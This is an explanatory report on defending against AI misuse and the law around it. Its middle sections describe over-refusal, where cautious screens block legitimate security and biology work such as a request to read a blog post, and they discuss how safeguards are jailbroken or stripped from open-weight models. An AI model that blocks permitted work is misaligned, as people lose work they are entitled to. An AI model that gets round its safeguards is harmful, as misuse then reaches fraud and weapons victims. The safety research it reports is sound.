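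Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would spread slowly through work where mistakes are costly. The AI Futures Project objects that they looked at the most cautious institutions. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. Much of this use bypassed the institutions that would normally test a new tool. If the AI Futures Project is right, misdeployment is a larger problem than their prediction suggests.

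The first three steps of the argument don't depend on any of these forecasts being right. The Arkansas formula already cut people's care in 2016. If superintelligence arrived in 2027, criminals would still be cloning voices and offices would still be using bad scores, at least for a time. Sceptics would therefore have good reason to want those harms stopped even if they were wrong about every date.

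The early arrival of superintelligence would change the value of some measures. A ten-year programme to replace a country's welfare software is a good investment if the next decade resembles the last, but a poorer one if superintelligence transforms government halfway through. Measures that work within months, such as extra checks on large payments or a requirement to corroborate a face recognition match before an arrest, would lose much less of their value.

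## Defences against misuse

Suppose a fraudster poses as a company's supplier to get the accounts department to pay a fake invoice. The fraudster asks a chatbot to write the email, follows up with a call in a cloned voice, and gives the number of a new bank account. Several people and organisations could stop this before the money is gone, but each sees a different part of the scheme.

| Defence | Who runs it | What it can take into account |
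|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Developer | The conversation so far |
| Screening requests and answers | Developer or hosting company | Usually one exchange at a time |
| Watching accounts | Developer or hosting company | Everything a customer sends over weeks |
| Limiting access to strong models | Developer | Who the customer is and why they want the model |
| Protecting the target | Email providers, banks, software makers, suppliers, staff | The message, the payment or the order itself |

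In refusal training, which is part of post-training, the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. Testers then look for wordings that still get a harmful answer, and the developer trains the model on those too. Bengio and colleagues describe the result as a cat-and-mouse game, because attackers keep finding requests that the training did not cover.

Screening adds a separate program, called a classifier, that can block an answer the model would otherwise give. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the version Anthropic developed against requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A first check, which needs very little compute, looks at every exchange using numbers the model already computes as it writes. A classifier that needs more compute examines only the exchanges flagged as suspicious, and reads each answer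 together with the request that led to it.

Account monitoring is slower. Analysts look for patterns across many conversations, then close accounts and sometimes pass their findings to the authorities, as Anthropic did with the spies and scammers described in its September 2026 report.

A developer can also decide who gets a strong model. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. The public gets Fable 5 with its safeguards on, while approved partners get Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its hacking-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners.

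### What a model cannot see

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that the main defences must lie outside the model. Their argument would hold even if models could not be jailbroken. A phishing email may only say that a deadline is near and ask the reader to open an attachment. The model never sees the attachment, which is the malicious part. So, as Hoffmann also pointed out, stopping a model from writing phishing emails would mean stopping it from writing ordinary ones too.

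They make the same point about propaganda. A model that refused to write anything false could still summarise true news stories accurately, and a propagandist could then add misleading context.

Giving a model more context, such as the user's identity, history and other files, might help it recognise misuse. "AI as Normal Technology", an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that this would make people less safe, because a system holding so much personal information would itself be a target for attackers. The essay instead recommends improving email filters, browser warnings and operating system security, which have been developed over decades to stop human attackers.

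The argument is convincing for email, but weaker for harms that no later defence reliably stops. By the time a platform removes a sexual deepfake, the victim's classmates may have seen it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that developers should train models to refuse requests for child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. They first treated intimate images of adults as a similar exception, then corrected themselves, because the model lacks the information to determine whether the person in the picture consented. But they consider refusing all nudity an acceptable tradeoff, unlike refusing all email. So even on their account, the right place for a defence depends on how much legitimate use it would block. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, makes much the same case for deciding where to put defences separately for each harm.

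Safeguards in the model also make misuse harder for people with little skill. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this for "casual threat actors". It matters a good deal if most people who would misuse AI are casual, as the teenagers who make fake nudes of classmates presumably are.

### How well the safeguards hold

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2025 that it had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many harmful requests, for every system it had tested. But the time experts needed to get answers about biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two leading systems released six months apart.

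That improvement is narrow. AISI found that other subjects were often much less well defended than biology, and that some recent systems could still be jailbroken with basic, widely known methods. More capable models were hardly any harder to jailbreak, and resistance depended instead on how much work the developer had put into its safeguards.

Cunningham and colleagues, all at Anthropic, report that testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break the company's newest screen. No tester found a single method that got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This is encouraging, but the testers had to follow set rules. Outside the paid testing programme, experts using automated tools did find universal jailbreaks for an earlier version. A successful jailbreak can also make the model perform worse. On a set of hard science questions, one model's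 accuracy fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent with one jailbreak method and to 32 per cent with another.

To turn the hours needed for a jailbreak into a measure of risk, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues suggest in *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse* feeding the estimated effort into a model of uplift, which estimates how many people would still succeed. The answer depends heavily on whether jailbreaks spread. Most attackers will give up if each has to put in seven hours of expert work, but if one expert posts the method online, others need only a few minutes until the developer learns of the flaw and fixes it.

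AISI does not expect safeguards to prevent all misuse. It thinks their main value is in delaying when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, which gives defenders time to prepare.

### Why most alarms are false

A screen can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Imagine one that catches 99 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. Suppose that one request in 100,000 is harmful. Out of 10 million requests, 100 are harmful and the screen catches 99 of them. It also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones. The chance that a flagged request is really harmful is therefore

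99 / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1%

The screen raises so many false alarms because it checks so many harmless requests. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, about half of the same screen's alarms would be correct.

Human review on this scale is expensive and intrusive. At two minutes per alarm, reviewers would spend about 340 hours on these 10 million requests. They would read about 100 innocent exchanges for every harmful one.

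A second check reduces the number of false alarms. If it catches 99 per cent of the harmful requests that reach it and clears 99 per cent of the harmless ones, reviewers are left with about 98 real cases and 100 false alarms. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, since both may flag the same harmless question from a chemistry teacher.

In a trial, Anthropic's new screen flagged 0.05 per cent of real traffic, down from 0.38 per cent for the previous version. The new rate is 50 exchanges in every 100,000, so if only one in 100,000 is harmful, at most 2 per cent of the flags can be correct. Nobody outside the company knows the true share of harmful requests, so the proportion of correct flags could be higher or lower.

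How much this matters depends on what the developer does after an alarm. Blocking one answer is a small nuisance to an honest user, so a developer can reasonably do it on weak evidence, but closing an account or calling the police would be indefensible when the alarm has only a 2 per cent chance of being correct.

Reviewing a whole account gives stronger evidence than judging a single request. With a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, an honest customer who sends 1,000 requests can expect one false alarm. If false alarms were independent, the chance of ten or more would be about one in nine million. They aren't independent, because a virologist may set off a biology screen every working day, but an analyst who reads the whole account can usually tell a virologist from a poisoner. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider reviewing accounts much easier than judging single requests, partly because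 investigators may be able to match an account to an attack that has already happened.

A company has to keep conversations to judge accounts, however. Forrester reports that Anthropic retains data from its newest models for 30 days to catch abuse spread over many requests, and points out that safety monitoring and potential government access are now closely linked. Some business customers had arrangements under which Anthropic kept nothing. For them, the company began a public trial in November 2026 of a system that looks for such abuse while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). This should reduce the business's loss of privacy, but it doesn't make employees' messages any more private from their employer.

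### Harmless work that gets blocked

Developers can catch more misuse by making a screen stricter, but a stricter screen also blocks more legitimate requests. Anthropic released Fable 5 with a very broad biology screen and planned to narrow it later, because the alternative was to delay the release until the screen was more precise.

Security researchers soon complained about the model's equally cautious screen for hacking. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM, who found that it rejected anything remotely related to hacking, even a request to read a blog post.

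In *The safety penalty*, a post for the security company Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) complains that restrictive models slow defenders down during an attack, while attackers use tools without such limits. Cisco sells security services, but the problem is real, because finding a flaw to repair it looks much like finding it to exploit it.

*BioFirewall* (2026) measured the trade-off between blocking toxins and refusing harmless sequences by asking Claude models to screen genetic sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83 per cent of the toxins, but also 38 per cent of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 did better, refusing 76 per cent of the toxins and 7 per cent of the harmless sequences. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of the toxins. Even refusing 7 per cent of harmless sequences would be unworkable for a laboratory supplier, since nearly all of its orders are harmless.

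### Open-weight models

Most of these defences depend on a company controlling access to the model, and a developer gives up that control when it publishes the weights. Users can then switch off any separate filter and undo refusal training with a little more training of their own.

Many open-weight models refuse fewer harmful requests than closed models to begin with. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, tested models with 1,849 requests for help with hacking. The leading open-weight model gave a forbidden answer to 44 per cent of them. The leading closed models all did so for under 16 per cent, and the best two for under 1 per cent. The researchers' employer, Scale AI, sells this kind of testing, but government testers found something similar. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by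 UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive hacking. It came out in July 2026, days before the Chinese company Moonshot AI was due to release the model's weights.

The open-weight model Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models. In a simulation with no defenders, it completed a 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. But AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that earlier open models matched closed ones released only four to seven months before them, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap stays about that size, limiting access to a strong closed model gives defenders about half a year to prepare before an open model matches it.

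Developers can make an open-weight model safer by filtering dangerous material out of its training data, so that it learns less that someone could misuse. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering resisted tampering ten times better than defences added after training. Filtering works better for a broad subject such as virology than for a narrow behaviour, and it may also remove knowledge that honest users need.

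### Protecting the target

The accounts department has the last chance to stop the fake invoice. In a call-back check, the employee rings the supplier on a number already on file before paying into a new account. Voice cloning does not help the criminal here, because the call goes to the supplier's own phone. The check would probably have saved Arup 25 million dollars, since the criminals had arranged the video call themselves. In 2024 a Ferrari executive stopped a similar fraud by asking a caller who sounded like the chief executive which book he had recently recommended. The evidence for such checks is mostly anecdotal, though the reasoning behind them is sound.

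In 2024 the FBI asked banks to freeze payments worth $850 million in about 3,000 fraud cases, and roughly $560 million was held. Victims had reported these cases quickly, so the same success rate would not apply to all fraud. Delaying large payments to new accounts gives more victims time to report the fraud before the money leaves. Since October 2024, British banks have been allowed to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours. These delays inconvenience honest customers, such as someone whose house purchase is due to complete that afternoon.

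Stolen passwords are easier to guard against. Google reported in 2019 that a code sent by text message blocked 96 per cent of bulk phishing attacks and 76 per cent of targeted ones, and that physical security keys blocked all of them. A security key works just as well against an email written by AI, because it checks the website's address, however persuasive the email is.

AI can help find software flaws before attackers do. In the final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted, repaired 43 of them, and also found 18 real flaws. Bengio and colleagues mention a Google agent that reportedly foiled an actual attempt to exploit a flaw the same year.

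But a repair doesn't protect a system until someone installs it. Verizon's 2025 breach study found that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix known flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, and fully fixed only about 54 per cent of them during the year. Axios reported that Anthropic's Mythos took 31 minutes to write a working attack on a Windows flaw that was already public. Finding flaws faster could therefore leave organisations that are slow to install repairs more exposed to attack.

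The sale of custom DNA offers a physical checkpoint against the misuse of biology. Laboratories commonly order this DNA from specialist companies, which can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this stage as the best place to guard against biological weapons, but so far the screening has been very unreliable. In a test reported in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers filled them.

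AI can also design proteins that work like a known toxin but have an unfamiliar sequence. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Science* in 2025 that screening software missed many such designs. After an update, the software caught about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. The team did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. The update shows that screening can improve quickly, but screening protects only against orders placed with companies that use it.

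Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well most defences outside the model work against AI in particular. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a model has too little context to be the main defence against fraud. For biological weapons, the defences outside the model are currently too weak to justify relaxing the safeguards within it.

### Labels and watermarks

Other defences are meant to show the public where a picture, recording or text came from. The simplest is a provenance label, a record stored in the file of how it was made. Under the main industry standard, Content Credentials, the camera or AI tool adds a digital signature so that software can detect later changes to the record. A screenshot does not preserve the label, and many websites delete it when a user uploads the file.

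A watermark is part of the content itself. In a picture, it is a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels that software can detect but people cannot see. In text, it is a slight bias in the choice of words. One method uses a secret key to divide the possible next words into a "green" half and a "red" half, changing the division at each step, and makes the model favour green words. In 200 words of ordinary writing, about 100 would be green by chance. If 130 of a text's 200 words are green, the odds against this happening by chance are about 90,000 to one.

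Editing a watermarked text weakens the evidence that AI wrote it. If a paraphrase leaves 115 green words, about one human text in 60 would have at least that many by chance, so a teacher who relied on this result would accuse some innocent pupils. Heavy editing can also damage a watermark in a picture, and Bengio and colleagues warn that people can forge watermarks as well as remove them. Anyone running an open-weight model can usually leave the watermark out, so a missing watermark is no evidence that a picture is real.

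Even an intact label helps only if people see it. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora, with its Content Credentials in place, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in the description, where few would look. The same year the publication Indicator posted 516 AI-generated items on several platforms and found that about 30 per cent were labelled. New legal duties to label content may have raised that share in 2026. Labels would still do little to protect an accounts department from telephone fraud, because phone calls don't carry them.

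## What the law requires

Most defences against misuse are voluntary unless a law requires them. A law can bind the person who does the harm, the platform that spreads it, or the deployer or developer of a system, but it prevents only what that party is able to prevent. The threat of prison may deter a blackmailer, but it does not help a disabled person whose care was cut because of a badly built formula, since nobody in that case committed a crime.

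Much of the relevant law never mentions AI. Fraud is a crime whether the criminal uses a chatbot or a typewriter. Since October 2024, British banks have generally had to refund customers whom criminals trick into sending money, up to £85,000 a claim. The bank that sent the payment and the bank that received it split the cost, so both have a reason to stop scams, and nobody has to prove that a voice was cloned. (The rule covers individuals, very small businesses and small charities, so it would not have helped a company like Arup.)

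The rules written specifically for AI are newer, and several have not yet taken effect.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | People who publish intimate images; platforms | Crime since May 2025, removal duty since May 2026 |
| EU ban on undressing systems | Developers and deployers | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Developers and deployers | Start on 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
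| EU duties for general-purpose models | Developers | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| New York City bias-audit law | Employers | Enforced since July 2023 |
| Colorado's law on automated decisions | Developers and deployers | Rewritten; starts on 1 January 2027 |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Employers and other businesses | Employment rules since October 2025, privacy rules from January 2027 |
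| California's frontier-model law | Developers | In force since January 2026 |

### Sexual deepfakes: wrongdoers and platforms

The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime in the United States to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic fakes. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. The Act does not punish making a fake. In Britain, sharing such a fake has been an offence since January 2024, and making one of an adult, or asking someone else to, has been an offence since February 2026. An EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making sexual deepfakes and then publishing them.

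Criminal law works best when the victim knows who did it, as with a classmate or a former partner. It is much less useful against an anonymous account in another country, which is why the American law also binds platforms. Since May 2026 they have had 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid request. They must also remove copies of the image, according to Hays Post's *FTC* (2026), which reprints the Federal Trade Commission's advice. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) tells victims where to complain if a platform misses the deadline. The agency can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, and in May it sent warning letters to a dozen websites.

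The duty to remove a picture begins only after someone has published it and the victim has found it. Civil liberties groups also object that the Act gives the person who posted the picture no right of appeal. A platform may be fined for keeping an unlawful picture but faces no penalty for deleting a lawful one in good faith, so a cautious platform will delete on weak evidence.

European law sets no fixed deadline for removing sexual deepfakes. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found that about one in six of the women was depicted in sexual deepfakes or associated with them. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were online at the time. Many of the other cases were pages that put a member's name beside a link to an undressing app, or search results left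 over from deleted pages. The researchers' criticism of the law, which does not depend on the total, is that its strictest duties apply to the largest platforms, while most of this material is on small sites, often run from outside the EU.

### The ban on undressing apps

The European Union has also banned the tools. The ban was not in the European Commission's original proposal of November 2025, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. National governments and the Parliament added the ban in 2026, after the Grok images.

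The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, forbids developers to supply a system intended to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It also forbids them to supply a system if such material is a foreseeable and repeatable result and they lack reasonable safeguards. An undressing app is an example of the first, and a general image generator with weak filters could fall under the second. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material.

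The ban on images of adults covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people that show intimate parts or sexual activity. It expressly excludes partly nude pictures that show neither. Many of the Grok pictures in the scandal that preceded the ban showed women in bikinis, so they would fall outside it. Allmendinger and colleagues note that the AI Act also does not count someone who uses AI privately as a deployer. A boy who uses AI at home to undress a classmate in a photograph therefore does not break the Act, though he may be committing a crime under national law.

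The ban was poorly enforced on the day it took effect. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reported that most of the biggest undressing sites were still accessible that day in at least two EU countries. Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026) gives the number as nine of the top ten. Benjamin Shultz, who tested the sites with Mantzarlis, said the ban was "still functioning as a recommendation, rather than a prohibition". They had uploaded an AI-generated picture of a woman to each site. Eight sites removed clothing, and six undressed her completely without charge. The only safeguard was a box in which users confirmed that they had consent.

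The ten sites had drawn over 38 million visits in October, more than six million of them from the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Only one site, governed by Estonian law, seemed to have gone. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are keeping such tools from spreading. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company, but Austria had not yet named an authority to impose it, according to a statement by Green politicians in APA-OTS's *Schilling/Grüne* (2026). One day is too short to judge the law, but the sites still online suggest that most operators were not frightened enough to close in advance.

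Other regulators have used older powers with some success. MLex's *Clothoff fake nudity AI tool banned from using Italian users' personal data* (2025) reports that Italy's data protection authority barred the undressing site Clothoff from processing Italians' data. Biometric Update's *Nudify apps face the wrath of online safety regulators* reports that a British provider of three widely used services blocked Australian users after Australia's online safety regulator took action against it. Britain's Ofcom fined the operator of another undressing site £50,000 in November 2025, though for failing to check visitors' ages. These measures reduced access in one country at a time but did not eliminate the software.

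The Next Web reports that Britain plans its own ban on undressing apps by the end of the year, but that such bans leave gaps. The campaign group AI Forensics examined small applications that users run on Hugging Face's website and found that only 3 per cent of those it audited moderated their output. A tool that nobody advertises for sexual use can still undress people. The EU's second test could apply to such a tool if somebody supplies it as a finished system, but it is harder to apply to a bare open-weight model that other people adapt. Shultz and colleagues therefore also want rules for app stores, payment companies and web hosts. An offshore site can ignore a European regulator, but it will struggle to make money if card companies refuse its payments.

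A ban can also be too broad. In July 2026 xAI sued to block a Minnesota law against technology that digitally undresses people. The blogger Mike Masnick of Techdirt thinks such apps are indefensible, but he calls the law "ridiculously overbroad" and thinks it probably violates the American right to free speech. The EU's ban is easier to defend because it has exceptions for consent, art and medicine, but these also give operators more ways to argue that the ban doesn't apply to them.

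### What Europe requires of deployers

The AI Act bans deployers from some practices and classes other uses as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, eight of which have been banned since February 2025. They include building face databases by indiscriminate scraping, which is how Clearview got its pictures, and inferring employees' emotions at work. Police use of live face recognition in public is also banned, with some exceptions. Searching old security footage for a match, which led to Robert Dillon's arrest in Florida, would be a high-risk use.

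High-risk uses also include sorting CVs, scoring borrowers and deciding who gets public benefits. The developer of such a system must manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the results and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. Public bodies must also assess the effect on people's rights before they start using the system. These duties address the faults of the Dutch and Arkansas schemes.

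They were due to apply from August 2026. The July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product such as a medical device. The stated reason was that companies lacked the technical standards they needed to work out how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

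A system already on the market before the deadline is exempt until its design changes significantly, so the delay can last beyond that date. A recruitment company could release CV-sorting software in November 2027 and keep selling the same version for years without meeting the new duties. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply. The amendment also means that employers no longer have to ensure that staff understand the AI they use, but only have to support their learning.

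By contrast, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo criticises the amendment for buying the EU time without fixing this. The Commission estimates the extra cost at €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026). Amsterdam spent about €500,000 on the welfare system it abandoned, so compliance would have added 5 to 8 per cent to the cost of that project. The percentage would be far higher for a small firm with a cheap product.

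A developer cannot check whether a system treats ethnic groups differently without knowing people's ethnicity, which European law normally forbids companies to record. The amendment lets developers and deployers use such data to detect and correct bias when no other method works, provided they protect the data and delete it afterwards.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, already restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where an exception such as explicit consent allows one, the person affected can usually demand human intervention and contest the result. The article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a deployer can try to avoid it by having an employee click "approve". Courts have applied the article despite some human involvement. In 2023 a Dutch appeal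 court found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to dismiss several drivers was little more than symbolic. The EU's highest court ruled the same year that a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. Britain, by contrast, has allowed more decisions to be fully automated since February 2026, as long as people can challenge them.

### Colorado and California

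Colorado passed the first broad American law on automated decisions in May 2024. It would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in areas such as jobs, loans and housing, and required deployers to carry out impact assessments. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then in May 2026, before it took effect, replaced it with a narrower law that begins on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and focuses on telling people that a system is involved, explaining unfavourable decisions, and letting people correct their data and ask for human review.

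The two versions would have addressed different harms. An explanation helps someone whose record contains a mistake. It would not have helped the sick Black patients whose needs the hospital algorithm underestimated, because each patient's data were accurate and the bias showed only when researchers compared thousands of cases. A required assessment of the whole system might have revealed it.

California has relied more on its existing laws. Since October 2025, its employment rules have spelled out that the state's ban on discrimination applies to hiring software, and that employers must keep the relevant records for four years. The rules do not require employers to test for bias, but a court can consider whether an employer did. Separate privacy rules apply from January 2027 to businesses that use automated technology for important decisions about people. These businesses must give notice,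 explain how they used the technology and, with some exceptions, let people opt out.

The privacy rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A reviewer counts as human involvement only if they know how to interpret the output, consider other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. This definition is sensible, and the two reviewers who saw only what ETS's voice software had flagged might well not have met it. But a regulator can apply it only by finding out what reviewers do in practice.

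### New York City's bias audits

New York City has the longest experience of whether deployers obey such duties. Its Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias in the past year. The employer must publish a summary and notify candidates. For each sex and racial group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio:

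impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool passes 30 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators have long treated anything lower as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum. An employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies as long as it publishes the figure. The audit does not cover age or disability, both of which are at issue in *Mobley v. Workday*.

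In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for these documents on the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may still have been complying, because the law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, a standard the city defined narrowly, and each employer decides whether its tool qualifies. When a website has no audit, a visitor cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, has one outside the definition or is ignoring the law. The researchers called this "null compliance".

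New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. When they rang the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, three quarters of the calls went to the wrong place.

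Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law because rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved. Employers also have weak incentives to comply. The fine for a first violation is at most $500, though fines can add up, while publishing a bad ratio gives useful evidence to any applicant who sues. The law has produced some audits that would not otherwise exist, but the two studies give no reason to think it has made hiring fairer.

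### What developers must do

A developer of a general-purpose model sold in Europe must document it, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The summary could help authors find out whether their work was used, a question that has mattered in the American copyright cases. Developers of models judged to pose "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Most leading developers signed a voluntary code that explains how to comply. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. According to the European Parliament's timeline, following the code does not give developers the legal presumption of compliance that following a formal standard would.

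The Act also requires labels. Since August 2026, developers of new systems that generate pictures, sound, video or text have had to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial, and older systems had until 2 December. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, with looser rules for art and satire. California has required hidden marks and a free detection tool from the largest providers since August 2026, and China has required both visible and hidden labels since September 2025. Such rules can help honest newspapers and platforms identify artificial material, but fraudsters will not label cloned voices, and a label does not reduce the damage done by an undressing app's pictures.

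California's frontier-model law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers whose models take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk and follow it. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which is 40 times the loss in the Arup fraud. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who report safety concerns. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

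### Why computing power is a poor guide

The EU also uses computing power as a trigger. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. For a language model, a common estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European threshold and less than a tenth of California's.

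Legislators like this measure because a developer can calculate it before training ends, and because it spares small companies. But it is a poor guide to harm. The first version of the image generator Stable Diffusion took 150,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips, according to its makers. Even running at full speed, the chips would have performed about 1.7 × 10²³ operations in that time, under 2 per cent of the European threshold, yet people have built undressing tools on models of this kind. The Arkansas formula needed no training run. Hoffmann also found that past harm correlates only weakly with capability.

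A threshold can also miss dangerous models. Better training methods produce more capable models with the same computing power, and a developer can make a model more capable after training by letting it work longer on each answer. The EU partly allows for this, since the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, and a developer above it can argue that its model is safe. Computing power is therefore a tolerable way to choose which models to examine first for their ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, but it is the wrong way to decide which welfare offices or employers need supervision.

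### The fight over state laws

The United States has no general federal law on AI, so states have written their own, and the federal government has tried to stop some of them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states with the loss of broadband funding. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national framework that would override many state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so companies still have to obey state AI laws until Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

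Supporters of an override say that a start-up cannot follow fifty sets of rules, that one large state can in effect regulate the whole country, and that the burden helps China. The first point has some merit, because Colorado, California and New York City each define an automated decision differently. Opponents reply that Congress has offered little to replace the laws it would cancel, and that states often deal with new harms first. The December order itself proposed to keep state laws on child safety. An override without a federal replacement would remove protection mainly for people subject to automated decisions, since a federal law already covers intimate images and ordinary fraud remains a crime everywhere.

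When xAI sued over Colorado's original AI law in April 2026, the Justice Department joined the case and argued that the law would push companies into discriminating by race to avoid unequal results.

That argument is about disparate impact, the doctrine that a practice can be illegal because it harms one group more than others, even if nobody intended the harm. The Supreme Court recognised the doctrine in 1971, and Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991. An employer can defend the practice by showing that the job requires it. In April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases as low a priority as possible. The agency that handles workplace discrimination complaints then decided to close its pending disparate-impact cases by the end of September 2025, and in December the Justice Department withdrew its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive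 federal money.

The administration says the doctrine treats unequal results as proof of discrimination and so pressures employers to hire by race. The worry has some basis, because the easiest way to equalise a score's results is to set a different cut-off for each group. But the 1991 law already forbids employers to do that with employment tests. Defenders of the doctrine say that a rule against intentional discrimination hardly applies to software, which has no intentions and whose buyers seldom know how it treats different groups. Their argument is the stronger one for AI, since Amazon's recruiting tool marked down women although nobody had programmed it to.

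The retreat limits what federal agencies do but does not change the statute. Applicants can still sue, as Mobley did, and so can states under their own laws. But an applicant has to pay for lawyers and get the data, which an agency could demand.

### Regulating uses or regulating models

Lawmakers can try to prevent harm from AI by regulating what people use it for or by regulating the models themselves. New York City regulates uses, California's frontier law regulates models, and the EU regulates both.

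Rules on how AI is used cover harm from both simple and advanced systems. A duty to test a benefits score, for example, applies whether the score comes from a table of points or a neural network, and it makes the office that knows what the score is for responsible for the test. Such rules are expensive to supervise because there are many thousands of deployers, and each has a reason to claim that the law does not cover its system. The rules are also nearly useless against criminals, who will not comply with requirements such as impact assessments.

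Rules on models apply to a few rich companies that a regulator can identify. If a company controls access to its model, improving the safeguards affects every customer at once, including dishonest ones. But as Narayanan and Kapoor object, developers often cannot tell what a customer will do with an innocent-looking answer. Developers also cannot stop a city from buying a sound model and using it for a task it cannot do.

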